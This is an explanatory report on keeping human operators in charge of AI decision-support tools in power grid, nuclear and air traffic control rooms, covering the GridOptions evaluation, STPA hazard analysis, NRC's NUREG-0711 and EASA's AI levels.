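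GridOptions is also a test case for AI4REALNET, a European Union research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control. The project's framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, allows three ways of working. In *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers information and may suggest actions, but a person carries them out. In *joint decision-making*, the AI and the operator can each decide and act, so each needs to keep track of what the other is doing. In *full AI-based control*, the AI carries out whole functions under the operator's direction, and people must be able to take back detailed control after a fault.

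GridOptions works only in the first way. Leyli-abadi and colleagues would consider the others only after the tool has proved reliable, robust and easy to explain. They note that it does not estimate its own uncertainty, and they list a comprehensive risk assessment as a first step still to be taken. TenneT may have made its own checks before installing the tool, but operators were already using it before a fuller hazard analysis had been done.

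Moving from advice to control can take very little new software. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* describes an agent that its developers first trained to run a simulated grid alone. They then added a screen that shows the agent's suggestions in under three seconds and has an operator confirm one. Removing the confirmation step would put the agent back in control, and that change of use calls for a new hazard analysis.

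Most grid companies are some way from that point. In a benchmark of tools that optimise grid connections, NESO, the British system operator, found only a handful of companies in the early stages of using machine learning. The tools' user interfaces were underdeveloped for control rooms, and the tools did not connect to the companies' control systems. Without that connection, a faulty tool cannot move a switch, but operators may have to copy information from one system to another, which is slow and prone to error.

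### The GridOptions evaluation

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of GridOptions with all eight of its users, who were senior operators. Two of the five researchers worked for TenneT. Each operator had a separate session in the control room, filled in a questionnaire on trust and acceptance, and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers recorded whether the operator completed each task alone, completed it with help or failed.

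Three of the eight operators then had a second session, in which they did a few broader tasks in their own way and rated the workload and the tool's usability. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent results in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not distort the ratings. They chose the third, who had weaker results, to see whether this made a difference.

None of the eight operators failed a task: four had no trouble, two asked only about the substation drawings, and two needed help more often. On scales from 0 to 100, they averaged 90 for task success and 69 for trust. The three operators in the later session rated usability 92 and workload 0. As a group, the operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they expected AI to help with their work.

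The recordings showed the same sequence of 20 steps each time, except that operators sometimes skipped the last two, which are to open a drawing of the substation and read off the exact switching actions. They skipped these steps because they already knew the actions. Viebahn and colleagues attribute this to experience, and they may well be right. But the drawing is the operator's last look at the details before acting. If a plan contained an unusual switch, an operator who skipped the drawing might order the usual one.

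Another important step comes early, when the operator chooses which day and version of the grid data to load. This choice determines the data in every later view. If the operator loads the wrong version, the congestion table, the plans and the substation drawing could all be wrong while still agreeing with each other.

The evaluation is good evidence that these operators can use the tool. All of TenneT's users took part, so the group was representative of them. But the researchers never gave the operators a poor plan to see whether they would reject it. They acknowledge this gap and also list high workload, stress and recovery from mistakes as gaps. With a workload score of zero, the operators also had plenty of time to check the tool, which they might not have in a storm.

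Later work has not yet filled the gap. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the official account of AI4REALNET's progress up to September 2025, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but gives no results from trials with operators. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis written with TenneT, Koster (2025) criticises current tools because information flows only from the tool to the operator, and proposes a more collaborative interface. Collaboration might help operators notice a bad plan, but it might also make them more confident in one, so an improved interface would also need to be tested for whether operators notice bad plans.

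### Finding unsafe actions with STPA

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) can find dangerous situations before anyone runs such a test. It is particularly good at finding accidents in which every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a control problem, in which a person or machine sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. If the feedback is false, late or missing, a command that seems sensible can be dangerous.

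STPA starts with the outcomes that must be prevented and works back to the commands that could cause them, whereas the task analysis of the generator started with the steps of each job and worked forward to how they could go wrong. Suppose the regional electricity company buys a switching recommender. Line A can carry 50 megawatts, and the company expects a peak of 58 this evening. The tool recommends moving a district with a load of 12 megawatts from line A to line B. Line B has the same limit and, according to the display, carries 30. After the move, line A should carry 46 megawatts and line B 42.

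Analysts first name the losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned consider unacceptable. This company's losses are injury, damaged equipment and homes without power. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The company's two hazards are a line carrying more than its limit and a line being live while a crew works on it. "The AI gives bad advice" is a possible cause of a hazard, so it does not belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who list causes at this stage easily overlook other causes later.

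Each hazard can be restated as a *constraint* that the system must satisfy. For example, no line may carry more than its limit, and no line may be live while a crew works on it. A constraint can also cover what must happen after a hazard occurs. If a line exceeds its limit, someone or something must detect this and reduce the load before the line disconnects.

The next step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback they receive. The operator is near the top, field crews and the control system are below, and the switches and lines are at the bottom, with commands going down and feedback going up. The recommender is beside the operator because it has no authority over anyone. The diagram shows formal authority but does not assume that everyone obeys. If operators approve nearly all of the recommender's plans, it has more influence than its position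 suggests.

Every controller in the diagram has a *process model*, its picture of the process it controls. A person's process model is a mental model. This operator believes that line B carries 30 megawatts, because the display shows 30. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often happen when the controller's process model is wrong, and lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Applied to the recommended switch, they look like this:

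| Kind of unsafe action | What the operator does | Why it could seem right |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Leaves the district on line A as the load climbs towards 58 megawatts | The tool shows no plan, and the operator concludes that there is no problem |
| Wrongly given | Moves the district to line B when line B already carries 45 megawatts | The display shows 30 megawatts |
| Mistimed or out of order | Starts after the last time to decide, or closes the new connection before the crew there has finished | The plan is still on the screen and does not mention the crew |
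| Wrong duration | Leaves the district on line B until a factory starts up in the morning and overloads the line | The tool checked only the evening |

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) sets out five parts of a precise description of an unsafe action. For the second row, the description would be: the operator (controller) gives (type) the order to move the district to line B (action) when line B already carries 45 megawatts (context), which overloads the line (hazard). The context is easy to leave out, but without it the description would fit an ordinary switching order.

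The final step is to write *loss scenarios*, which explain how the unsafe action could happen. For the second row, suppose a crew made an emergency repair in the afternoon and moved 15 megawatts to line B. The crew reported the change by telephone, but nobody entered it. The meter on line B has frozen at 30 megawatts. The recommender and the operator's simulation both use that figure, and the simulation predicts that line B will carry 42 megawatts after the move. The operator approves the plan, and line B now carries 57 megawatts. The frozen meter shows no increase, which the operator attributes to a slow display, and some minutes later the line disconnects.

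In this scenario the operator simulated the plan, approved it and looked at the result. All three checks failed because they relied on the same meter. Offering more plans would not have helped, since every plan that used line B would have started from the same false figure. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) notes that missing or wrong data can be common in real grids.

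STPA was developed for systems such as aircraft and power stations, and researchers have begun to try it on AI. Rismani and colleagues applied it to three AI systems, including one designed to warn of infections in premature babies, and found that it needed only a few adaptations. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) used it with eight participants to study a tool for welfare decisions, and found hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not reveal. These studies show that STPA identifies plausible hazards in AI systems, but they do not measure how many real accidents it would prevent.

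The method gives no probabilities, so the company still needs its own records to decide which scenario to deal with first. Another practical weakness is that the final step depends on imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) presents a more formal procedure for this step, partly because new practitioners can get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. But someone who has worked a storm shift would probably think of the unrecorded telephone call sooner than an analyst with a good template.

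### Three requirements for the recommender

Because a meter can freeze, the company needs to check the meter's readings against an independent measurement, for example from the other end of the line. A limit on the age of readings would not be enough, because a frozen meter can keep sending the same value with a new timestamp. The planned move leaves only 8 megawatts to spare on line B, so the permitted difference between the two measurements has to be well below 8 megawatts.

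> *Requirement 1.* Before it shows a plan, the software compares two independent measurements for every power line in the plan. If they differ by more than 3 megawatts or either measurement is missing, it withholds the plan and names the line.

An engineer can test this by freezing one simulated meter at 30 megawatts while the true load rises to 45. Under this requirement, the tool will withhold many plans in a storm that damages many meters, perhaps when operators most want them, so operators need enough practice to find a remedy without the tool.

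The last two rows of the table concern order and time. A plan that was safe at 18:20 may be dangerous at 18:45 or the next morning, so the company should not let it stay on the screen unchanged.

> *Requirement 2.* Every plan shows its steps in order, its latest start time and its expiry time. The software removes a plan once its latest start time has passed or a switch has changed position. The control system blocks the new connection until the crew there reports that it is clear. An alarm alerts the operator thirty minutes before a plan in use expires.

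Neither requirement covers an operator who accepts a bad plan that passes every automatic check, or who does nothing because the tool gives no output. Both cases call for the trial that the GridOptions evaluation left out.

> *Requirement 3.* In a simulator, under an evening-peak workload, operators reject at least nine of ten faulty plans before carrying them out and accept at least nine of ten sound ones. They also act in time on at least nine of ten overloads for which the tool gives no plan.

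The trial needs a figure for sound plans because an operator who rejected everything would otherwise pass. Faulty plans should be rare in the trial, or operators will be more suspicious than they are at work. If eight operators each reviewed five faulty plans and 45 sound ones, the trial would include 40 reviews of faulty plans. If the operators stopped the plan in 36 of those reviews, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than that range suggests because the same eight people made all the decisions. A company with so few operators should repeat the trial every year and combine the results.

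It also needs records from real shifts. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without a record of the readings and the plan as the operator saw them, nobody could tell after an overload which of the three requirements had failed.

### Who has the final say

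GridOptions leaves every decision to the operator, as does the agent with the confirmation screen. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* explains that the agent's developers chose this design to preserve human control and accountability. But leaving the decision to the operator protects the grid only if the operator considers each plan before approving it, and clicking "OK" can become a habit.

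An operator could easily get into the habit of approving plans without checking them. Suppose an operator receives ten plans a shift and one plan in 500 is dangerous. On average, 50 shifts pass before a dangerous plan appears, and by then the operator has approved hundreds of plans without harm. The operator still has the final say but little reason to expect that it matters. The company could require the operator to read the load on the receiving line from the independent meter and type it in before the "OK" button works. This takes perhaps 20 seconds and makes the operator look at the figure most likely to reveal the error, although people can learn to do this mechanically too.

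US grid operators still describe AI as an aid. After an October 2026 summit on AI at PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the eastern United States, its chief strategy officer ruled out autonomous operation. As Khan (2026) put it in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". The uses Khan lists include forecasting, outage planning and operator training. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is also paying for tools that would support operators in real time. In Europe, the Elia Group has presented ToOp, free software that suggests switching actions to grid operators. According to OVR News, it can calculate about a billion load flows per second.

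Some grid events happen too fast for operators to use their judgement. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid in the United States and Canada, issued an alert about computing loads, such as data centres. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) reports that NERC had seen large customers cut their demand, and power flows swing widely, within seconds, which left operators little or no time to respond. Requiring human approval would not help in such an event, because if a recommender needed three seconds to produce a plan and an operator needed 30 more to read it, the response would come too late.

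This is a strong case for automation, but a weaker one for letting AI control the grid. Protective equipment has long disconnected lines without human approval. Engineers can set its rules in advance and test them one by one, which is much harder with a learned model that responds to thousands of readings at once. NERC's remedies also go well beyond faster decisions. The alert sets out seven required actions on matters such as modelling, instruments, protection and control. According to Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, an accompanying non-binding guideline recommends clearer communication with large customers, better monitoring and possible controls on rapid load changes. NERC planned to send proposals for mandatory standards to the federal regulator by the end of 2026.

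Events that unfold over minutes are harder to judge. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, argues that recommendations can help operators make faster and better-informed decisions at critical moments. That is plausible, since operators spend much of the time before a decision is due searching for a remedy. But the same pressure tempts them to skip checking the independent meter and the substation drawing. Until someone has tested how operators handle bad recommendations under this pressure, it is safer to use a recommender for planning hours ahead, as TenneT chose to do.

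Planning ahead can also keep people in charge of automatic responses. In the afternoon, the operator and the recommender could work out which large customer the protective equipment should disconnect if line B exceeds its limit that night. The operator would then have hours to simulate the choice, call the customer and check both meters. If the line did exceed its limit, the equipment would carry out the operator's decision within a second.

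## Nuclear control rooms: deciding which tasks people keep

A grid operator who decides in the afternoon what the protective equipment will do at night makes the judgement and leaves the action to the equipment. Designers of nuclear power plants divide the work of a whole control room between people and machines in a similar way, years before anyone uses the room. In the United States, they must then justify the division to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

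The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, better known as NUREG-0711, sets out the method its staff use to judge applications to build, run or modify a plant. The guide has no legal force of its own. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2012) prepared Revision 3, which is still current. O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026) name it as the review procedure in the NRC's newest guidelines on control room interfaces. *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026), interim NRC guidance from March, adapts NUREG-0711 to new kinds of reactor.

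Much of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance on control rooms reflects past accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close, so the operators believed it was shut. The NRC now asks applicants to explain how the control room will show whether such valves are open or closed.

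### From safety functions to trials with crews

NUREG-0711 has twelve elements, from setting up a design team to monitoring staff performance once the plant is running. The table shows how five of them apply to one emergency, with two rows for the element that covers functions and their allocation. If a reactor loses its normal cooling, operators can pump cold water into the cooling system and let hot water and steam out through a relief valve, a technique called *feed and bleed*.

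| Step | Evidence the company must produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Every function that safety depends on, with the signs that it is needed, available, working and no longer needed | Remove heat from the reactor |
| Allocation | A level of automation for each function, with technical reasons | Operators start feed and bleed; automatic equipment shuts the reactor down |
| Task analysis | The tasks, with their time, workload, staffing and skills, and the alarms, displays and controls they need | Notice the loss of cooling, choose the procedure, start the pumps, open the valve, check the temperature |
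| Important human actions | A list of the actions that matter most to safety, and the method that found them | Get feed and bleed running in time |
| Interface design | A detailed description of the alarms, displays and controls, test results, and plans for when parts of them fail | A display of the valve's true position |
| Validation | Results of simulator trials with crews, the pass marks, and the limits of the trials | Crews restore cooling before the deadline |

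Under the NRC's criteria for the allocation step, a function can go to a machine if it has to happen within seconds, repeats constantly or needs very precise control. It should stay with people if it takes knowledge and judgement, or if doing it keeps them alert and aware of the plant's condition. There are also intermediate levels of automation. In *operation by consent*, the automation acts when operators direct it to, which is close to having a human in the loop. In *operation by exception*, it runs by itself until specific circumstances require a person, which is closer to a human on the loop.

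The company must count watching the automation, noticing when it fails and taking over from it as tasks for people. It must also consider all of the crew's tasks together, because allocations that each look reasonable can add up to a job the crew cannot do.

The simulator trials have the strictest rules. Nobody who worked on the design may run them. The crews should resemble the plant's real crews, the trials should include the smallest shift the plant allows, and nobody may train specifically for the test scenarios. The company is not allowed to pick its best crews, so the GridOptions usability study, which picked two operators for their good results, would not have counted as a validation.

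The company must state which measures decide whether the design passes, and allow for performance varying more at work than in a trial. If crews miss a pass mark, the company must fix the problem before accepting the design. It must also report what the trials could not reproduce, such as the pressure to keep the plant producing electricity.

These rules also apply when a company changes an existing plant. An AI tool that diagnoses faults would change the crew's tasks, so the company would have to revise the allocation and the task analysis, and probably run new trials. The NRC warns that a modification can affect how well people do work that seems unrelated to it.

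### Finding the actions that matter most

A control room crew performs too many actions to study them all equally. Analysts use *human reliability analysis* to identify how people could fail at each action and estimate how likely each failure is. They put these estimates into a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model of the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor core.

Suppose a plant's model predicts core damage from all causes ten times in a million years. In one sequence of failures, normal cooling fails once in ten years, the automatic backup then fails one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails to start feed and bleed one time in 100. Multiplying the three figures gives one core damage accident in a million years, or 10% of the plant's total risk.

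Analysts can measure how much the plant depends on the crew by recalculating the total as if the crew always failed. This combination would cause 100 accidents in a million years instead of one, and the total would rise from 10 to 109. The ratio of the new total to the old, about 11, is the action's *risk achievement worth*.

Suppose crews get another action wrong half the time, but it is needed in a combination of events so rare that their errors add only 0.05 accidents in a million years. If crews always failed at it, the total would rise from 10 to 10.05. Ranking actions by how often people fail would put this one first, but the company would make the plant much safer by working on feed and bleed, even though crews already get that right 99 times in 100.

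By the same calculation, if bad diagnoses from an AI tool raised the crew's failure rate from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100, the plant's total risk would rise by 20%. If good diagnoses halved the original failure rate, the total risk would fall by 5%.

Finding out which of these happens is much harder. A single failure in 100 simulator trials is compatible with a true rate from well below 0.1% to about 5%. To tell a 1% failure rate from a 3% rate with reasonable confidence, the company would need more than 700 trials with the AI and more than 700 without it. No plant has that many crews or that much simulator time. The multiplication also assumes that the failures are independent, but one faulty sensor could mislead both the AI and the crew.

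The NRC acknowledges that the quality of such an analysis depends heavily on how well the analyst understands the tasks and the causes of error. It asks companies to use the simulator to test the assumptions about important actions. Under the NRC's second method for finding those actions, which doesn't use probabilities, an action counts as important if the company's accident analysis relies on it, or if it is the backup for digital controls that could all fail from the same cause.

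The ranking then determines how closely the regulator reviews each action. Under separate NRC guidance on changes to human actions, high-risk actions get a detailed human factors review and low-risk ones get little or none. A company that underestimates an action's importance may therefore avoid the review that would have caught the mistake. This is a good reason for the 2026 interim guidance to have reviewers check a company's methods even if the company reports no important human actions.

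### What five minutes of checking costs

Time is easier to measure than a rare failure. For each important action, the NRC has the company compare the time needed with the time available, which comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves in the accident. The company works out the time needed from a written sequence of steps that includes thinking as well as pressing buttons and uses only the alarms and displays that would still work.

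Suppose the crew has 20 minutes to get feed and bleed running. It needs two minutes to take in the alarms and readings, four to diagnose the fault, one to find the procedure, and five to start the pumps, open the valve and confirm the flow. These tasks take 12 minutes, leaving a margin of 8. The company then installs an AI tool that offers a diagnosis, and the crew spends five minutes checking that diagnosis. If the rest of the work stays the same, the margin falls to 3 minutes.

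An accurate AI might save some of the crew's own diagnosis, and a wrong one might cost more than the check:

| Case | Minutes needed | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 8 |
| The crew checks the AI's diagnosis and also makes its own | 17 | 3 |
| The AI is right, and the check saves three minutes of the crew's diagnosis | 14 | 6 |
| The AI is wrong, and the crew spends four minutes in the wrong procedure before noticing | 21 | −1 |

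The crew in this example has less time to spare than before, even when the AI is right. The tool could still be worth having if it prevents wrong diagnoses, but the company can't justify it by saying it saves time.

A margin of 3 minutes is also too small for a crew that takes 25% longer over everything. That crew would need 15 minutes without the AI, leaving 5 to spare, but more than 21 with it, and would miss the deadline. NUREG-0711 sets no standard margin, so the company has to choose one, explain why it is enough and state how uncertain the time estimates are.

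One way to restore the margin is to limit the check to two minutes. The slow crew would then need 17 minutes at most, as long as the AI had not sent it into the wrong procedure. Another way is to have a second operator do the check while the first carries on, which adds no time if somebody is free. On the smallest permitted night shift, nobody may be free.

It also helps that emergency procedures respond to symptoms. The NRC asks for procedures that a crew can enter on the basis of what the plant is doing, without first working out why. If the reactor is heating up and no cooling water is flowing, the crew can start feed and bleed straight away. The AI's diagnosis becomes useful afterwards, when the crew wants to repair the normal cooling and has more time to check it. This leads to three requirements, with illustrative numbers:

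> *Display.* The screen shows the AI's diagnosis next to the readings that would look different if it were wrong. These readings come from the instruments without passing through the AI. A clock shows how many minutes remain to get feed and bleed running.

> *Procedure.* The crew enters the emergency procedure based on the plant's symptoms, regardless of the AI's diagnosis. If a reading conflicts with the diagnosis, or the check isn't complete within two minutes, the shift supervisor disregards the diagnosis until cooling is restored.

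> *Fallback.* If the AI stops or loses its data, the screen removes the diagnosis within ten seconds and sounds an alert. The smallest permitted crew, working without the AI, gets feed and bleed running within 15 minutes.

The company can test all three in the same series of simulator trials. The AI would be right in some trials, be wrong in others, and stop halfway through the rest. The crews would not know which kind to expect. If the AI were always right, the trials would measure only the third row of the table.

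### Fitts's list and its critics

The idea of giving people and machines the tasks each does better is usually traced to a 1951 report on air traffic control by the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues. The report listed people as better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at reacting fast, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. The same idea appears in NUREG-0711, whose stated aim is an allocation "that takes advantage of human strengths and avoids human limitations".

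Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized this approach in a 2002 paper. They argued that such lists assume a designer can replace a person with a machine in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. In practice, the machine changes what people do, what they need to know and how they can fail. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to spend less effort dividing up tasks and more helping people and automation work together.

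The five-minute check illustrates what they meant. A Fitts list might assign diagnosis to the AI because it can compare hundreds of readings at once. But the crew's four-minute diagnosis would then be replaced by a five-minute task of judging the AI's conclusion, and the crew may know less about the plant afterwards because it no longer works through the readings itself.

Defenders of allocation have several answers. The 1951 report itself urged caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they broke down. Dekker and Woods also criticised the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, who had themselves warned that automation changes human activity. Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list in 2014 as a simple, general rule to automate a function when the machine does it better.

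Other researchers question whether people and automation have to divide control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that a system can have high levels of both automation and human control. It also cites work on teams of people and software, where success depends on managing how they rely on each other.

NUREG-0711 answers much of the objection in practice. It requires the company to analyse the monitoring and backup tasks that automation creates, look at the crew's job as a whole, repeat the allocation as the design develops, and test the result with real operators. A designer who followed only the Fitts list would do none of this. Dekker and Woods's advice alone is harder for a regulator to use, because a reviewer cannot tell from "work together well" which designs to reject.

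The critics are still right about the allocation step. In its 2026 interim guidance, the NRC concedes that current methods offer no specific analytic tools for deciding when and how to apply new types of automation. It quotes Hugo and Engela, who wrote in 2005 about automation for a planned reactor and found most allocation methods "subjective and prone to error". The Fitts list is enough for easy cases, such as an action that must happen within two seconds. For a task like diagnosis, which a person or a machine could do, a company has little choice but to build a version and test it with crews.

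Even a good trial result is weak evidence of how the crew will perform years later. *The generative paradox* (2026) proposes judging an allocation of tasks by which skills people keep or lose, as well as by safety and workload. A person may understand an answer that an AI helped to produce and still be unable to reconstruct it. An operator who has spent five years checking AI diagnoses could likewise be unable to make one when the AI fails. The company should therefore repeat the fallback trial every year, with crews that have grown used to the tool.

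### How regulators treat AI

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*, it covers how to manage an AI system based on its level of autonomy and the consequences of its failure. NucNet reports that the regulators also called for "the right balance of trust" between operators and AI. CNSC, ONR and NRC (2024) state that the paper represents neither requirements nor guidance, and that any future rules on AI would go through each agency's usual process.

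The same month, the NRC held a public workshop on how its existing rules apply to AI. According to the NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop*, the workshop series was meant to prepare staff for safety reviews of future AI applications. The most relevant guidance for control rooms since then is the 2026 interim document, which covers automation in general. A company offering operators an AI tool would have to show that the tool's function allocation, tasks and trials meet the same standards as any other automation.

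Uses of AI in nuclear plants differ greatly in consequence and autonomy. Most of the recent growth is in document search. In August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for the US nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute among the bodies that helped develop it. Patel (2026), in *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?*, points out that plants have decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance to search, which makes such tools appealing.

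Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all 94 US reactors have had the chance to bring AI into their operations this year, and that most have taken it. The example it gives, NIVA, is a search tool and doesn't show that AI has transformed the control room. If an engineer uses a search tool to plan next month's valve repair, it may return an outdated procedure or miss a report of an earlier failure, but colleagues have weeks to notice. If a shift crew uses the same tool during an alarm to find out which procedure applies, the tool is advising operators, and the time they spend using it leaves them less time to respond.

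According to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*, the companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to simulators for training and analysis. If a plant used such software to score crews in a validation trial, it would need to check the scores against human observers' judgments, because the trial is the main evidence that the design is safe.

Published work on AI advice for operators is mostly research. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes an AI agent that supports crews as they follow procedures in digital control rooms. *AutoGraph* (2025) aims to automate the execution of procedures, using a map of how the steps relate to the controls on the screen. It argues that digital control rooms place new mental demands on operators, especially in abnormal conditions, and that added layers of software can hide what the system is doing. Automating procedures may relieve those demands,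 but it also adds another layer of software. A tool that carries out steps is also at a different level of automation from one that displays them, even if a crew member approves each step.

Patel (2026) reports in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University recently adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first for the United States. Automatic control does not require AI, and ordinary control software has regulated industrial equipment for decades. The test is therefore better evidence that remote operation is feasible than that a learned model could safely run a power station.

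Under Part 53, a set of US regulations for new reactor designs, a plant may adjust its output automatically to follow demand on the grid. An automatic protection system, an automated control system or a licensed operator must be able to reject the demand immediately if meeting it would be unsafe. Part 53 also requires function allocation and a staffing plan for an operating licence. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a 553-page NRC proposal to overhaul licensing, so the process may change again.

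The NRC expects that some new reactors will need little or no human control. If a design can meet the safety criteria without any operator action during an accident, its operators can hold a general licence instead of a specific one. These operators still decide whether safety equipment is fit for service, declare emergencies, notify the NRC, and authorise departures from the licence conditions in an emergency. A company that wants no licensed operators must ask for an exemption, and the NRC has no guidance yet for reviewing plans to give the operators' duties to unlicensed staff.

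## Air traffic control: grading AI by its share of the task

The NRC holds AI in a control room to the same standards as other automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for AI, which start with a grade for each system based on how much of a decision it takes over from people. EASA set out the grades in March 2024 in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning.

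Air traffic controllers still make their decisions themselves. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that today's tools warn of possible conflicts between aircraft and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. AI could change this. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and resolution among the concrete uses of AI in aviation.

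### Who decides, who acts and who can override

EASA started from the four stages of automation and added the question of authority, meaning who can make a decision without the other's approval.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | When the user can override the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | The user, with information from the AI | The user | Always, by ignoring it |
| 1B: assistance | The user, with suggestions from the AI | The user | Always, by ignoring it |
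| 2A: cooperation | The user, or the AI under the user's direction | The AI | At every decision and action |
| 2B: collaboration | The user or the AI, in a split that can change as they work | The user or the AI | At every action |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The AI | The AI | When safety requires it, after an alert |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | The AI | The AI | Never |

A screen that highlights two converging aircraft is at Level 1A. It moves to 1B if it proposes an action, even if the controller can only accept or change a single suggestion. At Level 2, the AI carries out actions. At 2B, it also takes over some authority, shares a picture of the situation with the user and can reassign tasks in real time. At Level 3A, people can no longer step in at every decision. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

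EASA does not make clear which level applies when a controller clicks "accept" and the software sends the instruction to the pilot. Its description of Level 2A covers automatic execution of a decision the user has made, but a note allows some automatic action at Level 1 too. Applicants in doubt must assume the higher level, so the tool would probably be Level 2A.

Issue 02 is guidance, not law. It covers only Levels 1 and 2, and only machine learning models that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposal the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI in every aviation sector. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, where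 a model learns by trial and error. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still presented both the specifications and Issue 03 as proposals. The paper also lists a Level 0, for AI that processes information in the background without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision.

### Describing the task

Suppose two airliners are flying at 35,000 feet on courses that cross at a right angle. Each is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so both will reach it in five minutes. In the training course that Carvell and colleagues describe, controllers must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. These two will break that rule in about four and a half minutes.

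The controller can solve the problem by sending one of the aircraft down to 34,000 feet. Giving the instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it takes 20 seconds, the pilot needs another 10 to begin, and the descent takes a minute. That leaves the controller about three minutes to notice the conflict and choose a remedy.

A company that wants approval for an AI tool for this task first tells EASA who will use it, including their roles, responsibilities and expected training. For each user, it lists the goals and the *high-level tasks* they perform with the AI. Here the goal is to keep aircraft apart, and one high-level task is to resolve a conflict. The company then defines the system, which under European air traffic rules includes people and procedures as well as equipment. For example, the system includes the procedure for calling a neighbouring control centre.

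Next, the company writes a *concept of operations*, which explains how people will use the system, who does which task, and what happens when the AI performs badly. It also sets out the *operational domain*, the conditions in which the AI should work. One limit can depend on another; for example, the conflict tool might handle 20 aircraft in clear weather but only 12 when pilots are steering around storms.

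EASA also expects users' representatives to take part in planning, design and testing. Engineers then break down the system's functions and mark the parts that use machine learning.

Under EASA's principles, a task can belong to the user or to the AI, but not to both. Resolving a conflict involves spotting it, choosing a remedy, telling the pilot and checking that the aircraft complies, so the company has to specify whether the user or the AI does each of these.

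When it assigns the level, however, the company should consider only the high-level tasks. EASA warns that dividing the work too finely could give a system too high a level because of a small function that nobody was meant to supervise. Leaving out small functions is sensible for grading but would be a mistake in a hazard analysis, because an unsupervised model that filters out false radar echoes could also remove a real aircraft.

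### How the level and the severity of failure set the duties

Two grades, the AI level and the *assurance level*, determine how much evidence the company has to produce. The assurance level depends on how serious a failure would be. For air traffic software it runs from 4 to 1, with 1 the strictest.

Every company must analyse safety, security and ethics in full. The depth of its other duties depends on the two grades:

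- *Assurance.* The company shows that its training data are correct and representative, and that the model works on data it has not met before.
- *Explanation.* Users get relevant information they can understand, with enough detail and in time to use it. A controller with three minutes needs much less detail than an accident investigator.
- *Oversight.* At Level 2, the company shows how people and the AI will work together. At 2B this includes how they communicate and how each knows what the other is doing.

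The AI level measures authority, but a tool with little authority can still be dangerous. If a Level 1B tool recommends a descent into the path of a third aircraft, a controller who trusts it may cause a collision. A Level 2B tool that rearranges labels on the screen has more authority but could do much less harm.

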